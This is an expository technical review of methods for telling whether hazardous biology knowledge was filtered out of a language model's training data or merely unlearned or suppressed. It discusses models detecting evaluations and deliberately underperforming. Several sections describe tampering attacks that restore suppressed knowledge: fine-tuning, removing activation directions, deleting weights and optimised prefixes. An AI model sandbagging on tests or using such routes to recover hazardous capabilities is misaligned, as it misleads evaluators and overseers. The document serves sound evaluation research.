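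*Visible reasoning*, the text that many models write before answering, can show why a model failed a question. The model might recall the right mutation in its reasoning and then withhold it, or it might try to derive the answer from general principles and make a mistake. Charnock and colleagues say that access to this text can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on ability. It is also useful with models that recognise tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can already tell evaluations from real use with high reliability, and some reason about how to respond strategically. Reasoning that mentions the test and a plan to fail it is strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence against it, since a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

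A *helpful-only version* is the most informative addition, provided that it doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama 3 models to stop refusing and, as in the safety-gap tests, the multiple-choice scores barely changed. The results on open-ended questions were less useful because the automatic grader sometimes marked more answers correct than the model had given without refusing, and the researchers trusted those figures less.

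Developers' own reduced-refusal models vary in how often they still refuse. Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" model without reporting how often it refused, and that models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused. Evaluators should therefore measure the refusal rate themselves before relying on a developer's label.

The evaluator should also ask whether the developer made the helpful-only version before or after any unlearning step. A version made before unlearning may answer questions that the released model cannot. Such answers would show that the model had once learned the material, so a claim that filtering had kept it out would be false. A version made after unlearning can show only whether the released model is refusing to answer.

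### Unlearned or filtered?

When refusal isn't a factor, evaluators can rarely tell an unlearned model from a filtered one by querying them, because developers of both aim for the same score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes an ideal unlearned model as scoring about 25% on WMDP, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) likewise treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting. A filtered model that never saw the material should score about the same. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, which of the two scored lower depended on the question format.

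Damage to neighbouring subjects is also a poor clue to whether hazardous knowledge was unlearned or filtered out of the training data. Li and colleagues found that their unlearning also removed knowledge of introductory virology, but a broad filter can do the same.

How a model fails hazardous questions is sometimes more revealing than its score. Doshi and Stickland show unlearned models answering such questions with nonsense, whereas a filtered model would be more likely to write fluent but wrong biology. Crude unlearning can also harm a model's handling of ordinary text. The unlearning method LLMU raised one model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on general web pages from 7.9 to about 30,000. Another method, RMU, raised it only to 8.5, an increase that an evaluator without the original model would never notice. A developer can also hide the nonsense by training the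 unlearned model to refuse.

*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that outputs can reveal unlearning. A simple classifier trained on outputs from models before and after unlearning could detect whether a model had undergone it. Across the experiments, accuracy was over 90% even when the prompts had nothing to do with the unlearned subject, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that it may be possible to infer what the developer tried to remove, even if nobody can retrieve the knowledge.

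An outside evaluator would struggle to use this kind of classifier on an unfamiliar model. The traces that Chen and colleagues found on unrelated prompts were clearest in the model's internal activations, which an evaluator limited to queries cannot see. The classifier also has to be trained on examples of original and unlearned models, and the evaluator may not have the original or know which unlearning method the developer used. Even a classifier that can tell an unlearned model from its original may not be able to tell it from a filtered model, which would have its own peculiarities. A positive result would be a good reason to ask the developer for fine-tuning access, but a negative result would not show that the developer had filtered the data.

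## Fine-tuning tests for leftover knowledge

Two models can give almost identical answers and still respond very differently to further training. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the outputs nearly matched. An evaluator limited to queries would have concluded that neither model knew Korean. But when the researchers trained both on Korean for 500 steps (weight updates), the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only one.

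The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves most of the old knowledge in the weights and adds a small change that stops the model from using it. Further training can disturb that change, sometimes even when the new text is unrelated to the subject. A model trained on filtered data has no suppressed knowledge to recover, so it has to learn each fact from text that contains it.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. A few examples may be enough to show a model which part of its knowledge to use. Teaching takes more examples because they have to cover the subject. In one of the paper's simplified models, each training example is drawn at random from a set of separate concepts. With 1,000 concepts, the learner needs about 7,500 examples on average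 to see them all.

An evaluator can exploit this difference by training the model on unrelated text, on part of the hazardous subject or on all of it.

### Benign fine-tuning

In benign fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects, and then repeats the hazardous questions. This text doesn't teach the hazardous material, so a large rise in the score has to come from something already in the weights. The test also takes little compute. Doshi and Stickland ran it with general web text on a model unlearned by RMU, which took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU).

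The RMU version, one of the unlearned models that looked almost ignorant in the query tests, scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned it on just five samples from the material that the unlearning should have left alone, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. That is about 400 more correct answers, which five short samples could not have contained. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) cites this result as a sign of weak unlearning, although it criticizes many such tests.

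A small rise in score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The training may have made a model with garbled output fluent again, or taught it to pick an answer option where it previously wrote nonsense. The evaluator can check for this by giving the same training to a model that lacks the knowledge, and by asking harmless questions in the same format before and after training.

If fine-tuning on Wikipedia does not change the model's score, the model probably hasn't undergone one of the common, fragile kinds of unlearning. The result is weak evidence if the developer expected the test. Anyone can train a model on Wikipedia, so the developer could keep adjusting the unlearning until the knowledge stayed hidden after that training.

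### Teaching some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a stronger treatment that still avoids giving away the answers. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

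I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

One test for leftover knowledge uses facts that cannot be guessed from one another, split at random into a training set T and a held-out set V. The developer's unlearning covers both sets. The evaluator then retrains the model on T and asks it about V. If the model now answers the questions in V correctly, the retraining cannot have taught it the answers, so the weights must still have contained them.

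Deeb and Roger mostly used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and a method that makes the unwanted text less probable while preserving ordinary text. Their facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. In each run they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others, and they repeated this with a second choice of held-out questions. They searched over six learning rates, which set the size of each update, and kept the best score from up to six passes through the data. They summarised the outcome as

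recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

The recovery rate for knowledge from the original training was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. This means that most of the supposedly removed information was still in the model.

This ratio isn't corrected for guessing, which matters when the original model isn't very accurate. Suppose the original scores 60% on four-option questions. An unlearned model with none of the knowledge left would get 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 42%. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting 25 points from both scores before dividing. In this example, a raw recovery rate of 88% becomes about 79%, and the rate for the model that only guesses becomes zero.

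The test works only if T reveals nothing about V, so Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and randomly chosen birth years. After retraining on some of the birth years, a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest. This is only slightly above guessing, and they put the sampling error at up to about 5.5 points. Real subjects rarely offer such independence. Feng and colleagues tried a similar check with TOFU, a widely used set of questions about fictional authors. When they trained a model released before TOFU existed on questions about some of the authors, its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn.

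*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives different evidence of the same problem. A model trained on TOFU without the target facts still gave many correct answers about them, including some that seem hard to infer. Without a control model like this one, an evaluator could accuse a developer of hiding knowledge that the test itself supplied.

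In Feng and colleagues' experiments, unlearned knowledge tended to return after fewer retraining examples when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data, whether quiz questions or running text. An outsider usually doesn't know which format the developer used, and so should try both.

Deeb and Roger also tried to defeat their own test. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%. So the method can work even when a model has been trained to hide only some facts, at least in this artificial case. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if the unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering one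 fact would then not recover the others. The method is also poorly suited to skills such as writing computer code, which are hard to divide into pieces that reveal nothing about one another.

Deeb and Roger's results give evaluators reason to be wary of demonstrations that use planted facts. When they added the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three unlearning methods left a recovery rate below 35%. The same methods had failed on knowledge from the original training. A developer could therefore teach a model harmless invented facts and convincingly remove them with a procedure that would not remove its knowledge of virology.

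### Training on the whole subject

In the most aggressive test, evaluators train the model on the hazardous literature itself and record how its score rises. This text contains the answers, so almost any model will improve and the final score proves little. The evidence comes from comparing the model's learning curve with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a small image classifier trained without a certain set of images needed an average of 3.33 passes to learn those images, while versions unlearned with the paper's own method needed 1.00. Without the first model for comparison, evaluators could not have told whether one pass was fast. Deeb and Roger regard the lack of such a baseline as the main weakness of tests based on relearning speed. For large language models, producing the baseline is also the part of the test that takes the most compute,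 and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining from scratch computationally infeasible.

Researchers outside AI safety use the same idea. *Lost but not erased* (2026) looks for traces of a forgotten language in speech models by counting the steps they need to relearn it. It tests accuracy every 100 steps and interpolates to estimate when each model crosses a fixed threshold. This comparison can mislead if one model starts closer to the threshold. To account for this, *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) measures how much better the previously trained model does on each fact before relearning begins, then estimates its speed advantage for facts on which it starts no better. The speed advantage remained in every fit. The adjustment covers only differences that the initial test could measure.

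Donoway and colleagues offer a way to compare whole curves. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up how much worse the model predicts each new training answer than the finished model predicts fresh ones:

EDL = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the model's prediction error on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before it trains on that example, and L_test(θ*) is its average error on new questions after training. When errors are measured in bits, the total estimates how much generally useful information the training added.

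As an invented example, suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach 0.5 bits after training on 2,000 examples. The first model reaches 0.5 bits within 20 examples, so its EDL is at most 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over all 2,000 examples, averaging 0.75 bits above its final level, so its EDL is about 1,500 bits. The models have the same scores before and after training, but training had to supply about fifty times as much information to the second. An evaluator would expect this pattern if the first model had hidden knowledge and the second had none.

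The measure depends on the training settings, so these must be the same for both models. Donoway and colleagues warn that models tend to learn the answer format first, which causes an early fall in error unrelated to the subject, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their paper develops the theory on simplified cases and therefore gives no cut-off in bits above which an evaluator could conclude that a real model lacked the knowledge before fine-tuning.

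### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

O'Brien and colleagues had the comparison models that outside evaluators usually lack. Their 6.9-billion-weight models all had the same architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens. The main stage used 500 billion tokens, and the final stage used 50 billion, with more scientific text and worked questions in the mix. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the model with the strictest filter in both stages scored 43.2%, and the model with the lighter filter in the final stage scored 44.8%.

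The team also tried to suppress hazardous knowledge in the unfiltered model with *circuit breaking*, which adds small trainable matrices to several layers. Training adjusts these matrices so that hazardous text produces internal activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations on harmless text stay close to the originals. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which the researchers disturb the activations to provoke unwanted answers and train the model to resist.

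Queries did not clearly distinguish the filtered models from the circuit-broken ones. Circuit-broken models scored somewhat lower on the cleaned multiple-choice questions, while filtered models scored lower on the fill-in questions. Circuit-broken models were more resistant to prompts that included 16 solved examples, and filtered models were more resistant on average to prompts optimised by software.

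When the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a benign collection of Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models rapidly regained their scores on hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not improve. The researchers had made all the models, so they knew that this result matched the differences in their training data.

They then trained on the whole subject, using the sensitive biology papers they had based their filter on. The runs lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens over two passes through the papers. The longest comparable published attack the team found had run for 3,000 steps. Two runs updated all the weights, and two used LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only small added matrices. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. The team estimated that the filtered models resisted more than ten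 times as much tampering as models with the best earlier safeguards added after training.

These numbers are large for a fine-tuning test but small for an attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs (34 GPU-hours), while training one of the models from scratch took roughly 15,600 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get than compute, but they did not study how the difficulty of collecting it affects the attack.

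O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions that specialists could answer from memory and that anyone could answer after reading an abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, so they could understand the biology and lacked only the facts. Circuit-broken models often failed even with the abstract. An evaluator could use this difference as a query test, because a model that reads other science well but cannot use a virology abstract probably has some form of suppression. The developer may also have filtered the training data, since the two methods can be combined. The combination resisted more kinds of attack in their tests than either method alone, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant abstract in the prompt.

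In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried the paper had presented filtering too optimistically. It had focused on what filtering could achieve, and he now thought it should have stressed that filtering is not enough to protect open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing text. He also regretted having argued that people with access to such text would gain little from a model. He noted that he knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. His criticism concerns how much protection filtering provides, and the measurements still support the narrower conclusion that these models lacked the knowledge before the attacks began.

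### Fast learning without hidden knowledge

A model that quickly becomes good at virology during fine-tuning may be learning it from the training papers rather than recovering leftover knowledge. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that training on high-quality demonstrations can give a model behaviour it could not have produced before. A stronger model also has more background knowledge to combine with the same papers, so it may fill gaps that a weaker one could not.

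Glarou and Jaggi found that models can quickly relearn a subject that was filtered out of their training data. They trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights from scratch, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their filter ranked documents by medical content and removed the top-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted held-out papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

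| Model size (millions of weights) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest model with document filtering caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The filter had removed some 4 billion of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train its unfiltered counterpart, and so little text cannot replace the facts in those 4 billion. The model probably learned mostly the vocabulary and style of PubMed papers, which improves prediction of every sentence, and combined them with medical knowledge the filter had left in. An evaluator who treated fast relearning on this measure as proof of hidden knowledge would have wrongly accused the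 developer of not filtering.

This is also why the result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted text. Factual questions are the better measure for a claim about missing knowledge.

Scores on factual questions can also rise without the model having recovered or learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology papers to the training data, expecting them to make the real facts harder to learn later. Fine-tuning on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The papers should not have taught correct answers, and the researchers suspect that the training made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the questions.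 A gain of a few points after training on biology text is therefore weak evidence that a model had hidden knowledge or learned new facts.

An evaluator may have no comparison model that was trained on unfiltered data or that never saw the hazardous material. She can still measure how quickly the model being tested learns facts it cannot already know. She could write questions from harmless biology published after the model's training ended, match them to the hazardous questions for difficulty, and fine-tune the model on each set with the same settings. If the model needs 400 examples to reach a given score on the new material but only 20 on the hazardous material, hidden knowledge is a reasonable explanation. If it needs 300 on the hazardous material, the difference could come from how easy the facts are to guess.

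### Slow learning without filtering alone

The right-hand column of the table shows the opposite problem. DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's method, uses some of the removed medical documents as negative examples. Once every 50 steps of ordinary training, it updates the weights to make this text less probable. At the largest size, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20.36 times as many as after filtering alone. At the smallest size, the ratio was only about three. Every model eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the largest model's training data.

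The DETER model's training data went through the same filter as that of the model that caught up in a twentieth of the tokens. Its training also included some of the medical documents that the filter removed, but only to make it predict them badly. An evaluator who assumed that slower learning meant less knowledge would wrongly conclude that the DETER model had the cleanest training data. Suppression slowed learning even in a small model trained without any filter. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or store what they have in a way that hinders further learning. Slow relearning is more direct evidence of the resources needed to restore an ability than of what the training data contained.

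Distillation is a more serious obstacle to working out a model's training history. When Lee and colleagues trained fresh models on the outputs of unlearned ones, the fresh models relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned models did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The result was weaker in one arithmetic test with RMU, an unlearning method that had removed multiplication and division less cleanly before distillation.

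A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a random one. The researchers shrink the weights and add noise,

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where N is random noise, β its scale and α the degree of damage, then repair the copy by training it on the unlearned model's outputs. More damage makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. It worked less well on a ready-made Gemma model with 2 billion weights. Relearning of WMDP material slowed, but the model lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU, possibly because the team could afford only a very short repair.

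A slow learning curve is therefore good evidence that a distilled model's weights lack the knowledge, but evaluators can't use it to tell whether the developer used distillation or filtering. For that, they would need training records or evidence about the older model.

Relearning can also be slow because the evaluator chose poor fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They needed a longer search over learning rates and training lengths than for the other methods.

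### What a developer's interface can block

These fine-tuning tests require the evaluator to choose the data, adjust the training and run the same procedure on another model. A developer who offers fine-tuning as a service controls all three. Terms differ between companies and change often, so it is more useful to consider how restrictions would weaken each test than to describe the current terms.

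A service that screens training files may reject papers on dangerous viruses, which rules out training on the whole subject. It may also reject multiple-choice questions on the same material, which prevents the evaluator from teaching the model some hazardous facts and testing it on others. Wikipedia articles should pass the screening. If the service removes examples without reporting it, an evaluator may believe she trained the model on 628 questions when she trained it on only 200, so she should ask the service how many examples it used.

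Fixed fine-tuning settings mostly make negative results less reliable. Deeb and Roger had to search over learning rates even for ordinary unlearning methods, and Lee and colleagues judged each model by its worst result across several learning rates. If an interface offers only one low rate or a few passes through the data, the test may miss knowledge the model still has. To check for this, the evaluator can include some harmless invented facts in the training file. If the model hasn't learned those by the end, the training was too weak to show whether any virology knowledge remains.

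A developer may also mix its own safety examples into every customer's training data, or repeat its safety training afterwards. This protects the public but works against the test, because it may restore the refusals or suppression that the evaluator is trying to remove. The evaluator could not detect this from the invented facts, since the safety examples need not affect them. Only the developer can say what it adds, and an evaluator would have to ask for a version of the service without the added safety training.

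Without a comparison model, learning curves are almost impossible to interpret and the recovery rate has no denominator. The evaluator can substitute another model of similar ability on the same service if its developer doesn't claim to have filtered or unlearned the subject. This shows how a knowledgeable model responds to the same training, but not how fast a model without that knowledge would learn. If the service returns only written answers without probabilities, the evaluator cannot calculate EDL or track prediction error.

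Benign fine-tuning is the test least affected by these restrictions. It needs little data, none of it objectionable, and a jump from 30% to 60% after training on Wikipedia is strong evidence of hidden knowledge even without a twin. Teaching some facts and testing others still works if the service accepts the questions. An evaluator may be able to use less sensitive facts that the developer's filter should also have removed, such as the history of old weapons programmes, though recovering those would be weaker evidence about the most dangerous material. Training on the whole subject is realistic only with the developer's cooperation or access to the weights.

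The restrictions on commercial fine-tuning interfaces weaken a result that finds no leftover knowledge much more than one that finds some. A filtered model's score would stay flat after benign fine-tuning through such an interface, but a low learning rate, added safety training or a well-hardened unlearning method could also keep the score flat.

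## What full weight access adds

An evaluator who has the weights doesn't depend on a developer's fine-tuning service, so the service's file screening, fixed settings and added safety examples no longer limit her tests. She can also run tests that no such service offers. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets her run any process on the model but not copy its parameters, and this is enough for all these tests. The table lists the main additional tests and how to interpret their results.

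| With the weights, an evaluator can | Evidence for residual knowledge | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on any data with any loss function | Harmless text brings the score back | The score stays flat under training that restores known unlearned models |
| Repeat tests without limit | Recovery recurs with new random seeds and held-out questions | Long searches find no more than they find in a model without the knowledge |
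| Calculate the exact probability of any answer | The model favours true hazardous facts over comparable facts it cannot know | It treats both kinds alike in several wordings |
| Change internal activity or delete weights | One fixed change restores hundreds of answers | No change helps more than it helps a model without the knowledge |
| Compare the model with a released base model | The base model knows the answers and the finished model doesn't | Both fail where similar models succeed |

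Unlimited repeats can inflate the reported score, because the best result from 100 settings is partly luck. On the 868 cleaned WMDP-Bio questions, a pure guesser's best score in 100 independent runs would be about 29%. The evaluator should give the comparison model the same number of tries, or choose the setting on half the questions and report the score on the other half.

Many developers of open-weight models also release the base model, the version from before chat and safety training. If the base model scores 70% on hazardous biology and the finished model scores 30%, the developer removed or hid the knowledge after the first stage of training, so filtering in that stage can't explain the low score. If both score 30%, unlearning after the base model isn't the cause, but the developer may have applied unlearning to the base model before releasing it.

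### Exact probabilities

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, points out that a model may never write out an answer it was trained to forget, yet still assign it a high probability. An evaluator with the weights can measure the probability the model assigns to any sentence she chooses.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a test on such probabilities. They taught invented facts to nine open models with at most 1.7 billion weights and produced 820 versions that were meant to have unlearned some of them. They also trained reference models on the same data without those facts. For each fact i they calculated

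Δᵢ = NLL_unlearned(i) − NLL_base(i)

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is higher when a model assigns the fact a lower probability. The base is the model before it learned any of the invented facts. After successful unlearning, Δ values for the forgotten facts should be similar to those for other invented facts the model never saw. If they are clearly lower, some knowledge remains.

In a final check on 45 combinations of model and random seed, the test rejected the model that had unlearned nothing all 45 times and accepted the reference 44 times. The test had to include new wordings because some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the phrasings used in training but still gave paraphrases of the forgotten facts too much probability, by 2.82 nats on average, or a factor of about 17.

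The test also needs enough control facts. With m forgotten facts and n never-learned ones, the smallest p-value that its exact rank test can produce is

1 / C(m + n, m)

where C counts the ways of choosing m items from m + n. Four facts of each kind give 1/70, which is too large to reject any model when testing 20 at once. Sixteen control facts lower it to 1/4,845. Control facts are cheap because nobody has to train a model on them.

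Two problems limit this test for real hazardous knowledge. A model that learned virology during its original training usually has no earlier version that lacks only virology, so the evaluator has to find a substitute for the base. A developer can also suppress the probabilities directly. When Yang and Yeung subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the supposedly forgotten answers, the model passed every probability test in 12 of the 45 cases, even though its knowledge was intact. Relearning tests or inspecting the model's internals would catch this.

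### Recovering answers without new hazardous text

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues used weight access to test whether unlearning differed from refusal training. They worked with Zephyr-7B, an open model now long out of date, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before it was altered. The table gives the percentage scores of the three altered versions after each attempt to bring the knowledge back.

| Treatment | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
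|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Training on ten harmless samples restored 92% of the points that RMU had removed, 66% of those removed by NPO and 80% of those removed by refusal training. Training on a thousand harmless samples restored the full score in all three cases. The often-cited 62.4% for RMU after training on five samples is less clear evidence, because Feng and colleagues describe those samples as harmless text, but Łucki and colleagues list them as hazardous in their own results.

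The second treatment resembles refusal ablation, but it removes the average difference between the original and altered models' activations at each layer. This fully restored RMU's score without any training. The removed directions are averages that stay the same for every question, so they are unlikely to have supplied hundreds of separate answers.

Deleting weights gives evidence that is even harder to dismiss, because it can't add facts to the model. The researchers looked for weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. They deleted 0.9% of the weights in the RMU version, 2.0% in the NPO version and 2.4% in the refusing version, and each version's score rose by at least ten points.

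The prefix is the weakest evidence of the four because it may supply part of the answers itself. Feng and colleagues estimate that its 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits are enough to specify 55% of the test answers. This doesn't prove that a prefix optimised on six questions contains the answers to hundreds of others. But they also optimised a prefix on a copy of a small Llama model that they had trained on the test questions, and that prefix raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. When they judged written answers instead of the most probable letter, the prefix that had given Zephyr a score of 53.9% gave it only 26.3%.

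The scoring method also affects fine-tuning results. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to restore the original accuracy when they scored the model's most probable answer letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for NPO. An evaluator with the weights can calculate both scores and should report both. NPO may have removed more knowledge than the letter scores suggest, though it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by six points.

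### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Łucki and colleagues designed their attacks for particular unlearning methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared a standard set of attacks across many methods. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one model published by another group, for a total of 65 models.

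Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Three of these used software to optimise the text, one used another language model to improve it, and one was a fixed prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't force the right answer to a particular one.

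Four of the unlearning methods are new here. Gradient difference makes hazardous text less probable while keeping ordinary text probable. ELM trains the model to imitate somebody who doesn't know the subject, TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and PB&J alters its activations to worsen its answers on the unwanted subject. The table shows the best checkpoint for each method. WMDP-Bio scores are percentages, and the last column gives ratings out of 10 for long written answers.

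| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
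| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Fine-tuning recovered the most. For six of the eight methods, a single weight update on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points. Some of the other runs used hazardous papers and may have taught the model a little, but a single update on harmless text is very unlikely to have done so. Che and colleagues say that all their runs used at most 16 updates, although their list of settings includes some with 50.

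Only TAR resisted tampering, with the best attack raising its score by just eight points, to 36%. The TAR model's writing was also so poor that general damage to the model may partly explain its low score. An evaluator who saw only this small rise might have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was missing.

Che and colleagues then tested whether tampering could predict how well prompt attacks would work. The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. If thorough fine-tuning recovers no hazardous knowledge, prompts probably won't recover any on the same test.

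Fine-tuning gives a cautious upper estimate of how well prompts will work, but doesn't predict it accurately. The circuit-broken model rose to 66% under tampering but only to 28% under the best prompt. Gentler changes better indicated which models prompts would break. Activation changes, weight deletion and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text tended to succeed more on models where prompts also succeeded more. This correlation was weaker for the institute's attack, and held mainly for weight deletion and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt results from 0.77 to 0.83.

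All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and many are checkpoints of the same training run, so they are far from 65 independent cases. The results on WMDP-Bio also carried over poorly to the institute's own biology test. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64, and after the researchers allowed for that correlation, most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio did little to help predict results on the other test. An evaluator therefore needs to run the attacks on every test that matters for the claim.

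### Reading internal activity

Evaluators can also look for knowledge in the model's activations without getting it to answer. The simplest way is to train a small classifier to pick out right answers from them. Success doesn't prove that the model has the hazardous knowledge, because the model may represent only enough general biology to make the right option stand out, or the classifier may have learned the subject from its own training examples.

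A control model that never saw the material shows how much of the score comes from these other sources. If the classifier scores 60% on the suspect model and 55% on the control, only the five-point excess could be evidence of residual knowledge. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) does the same with image classifiers that have unlearned a category, counting only the recovery beyond that of a model retrained without that category. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also recommends comparing internal traces with those in a retrained model.

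Some readouts use a second language model to describe the first one's activations in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that these descriptions often reflect what the second model knows. On six sets of factual questions, the better of two methods averaged 64% with a Llama model, and the same Llama model also averaged 64% when it saw only the original text. An evaluator using a second model that knows virology well could therefore wrongly conclude that the first model knows virology too.

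Readouts can miss knowledge too. Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities. Even at the best layer, it scored only 31.8% on the RMU version, though the same model scored 64.7% after they removed one direction per layer. The unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the logit lens couldn't decode.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tried to avoid this problem by letting the original model do the reading. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original one, layer by layer, and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. They do the same with a control model that never saw the facts. If U_l is the fall at layer l with the unlearned model's activations and R_l the fall with the control's, the score is

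UDS = Σ R_l · clip(U_l / R_l, 0, 1) / Σ R_l

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums cover the layers where the control causes a clear fall. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as the control's, and 0 means that the original model can still read the answer from them.

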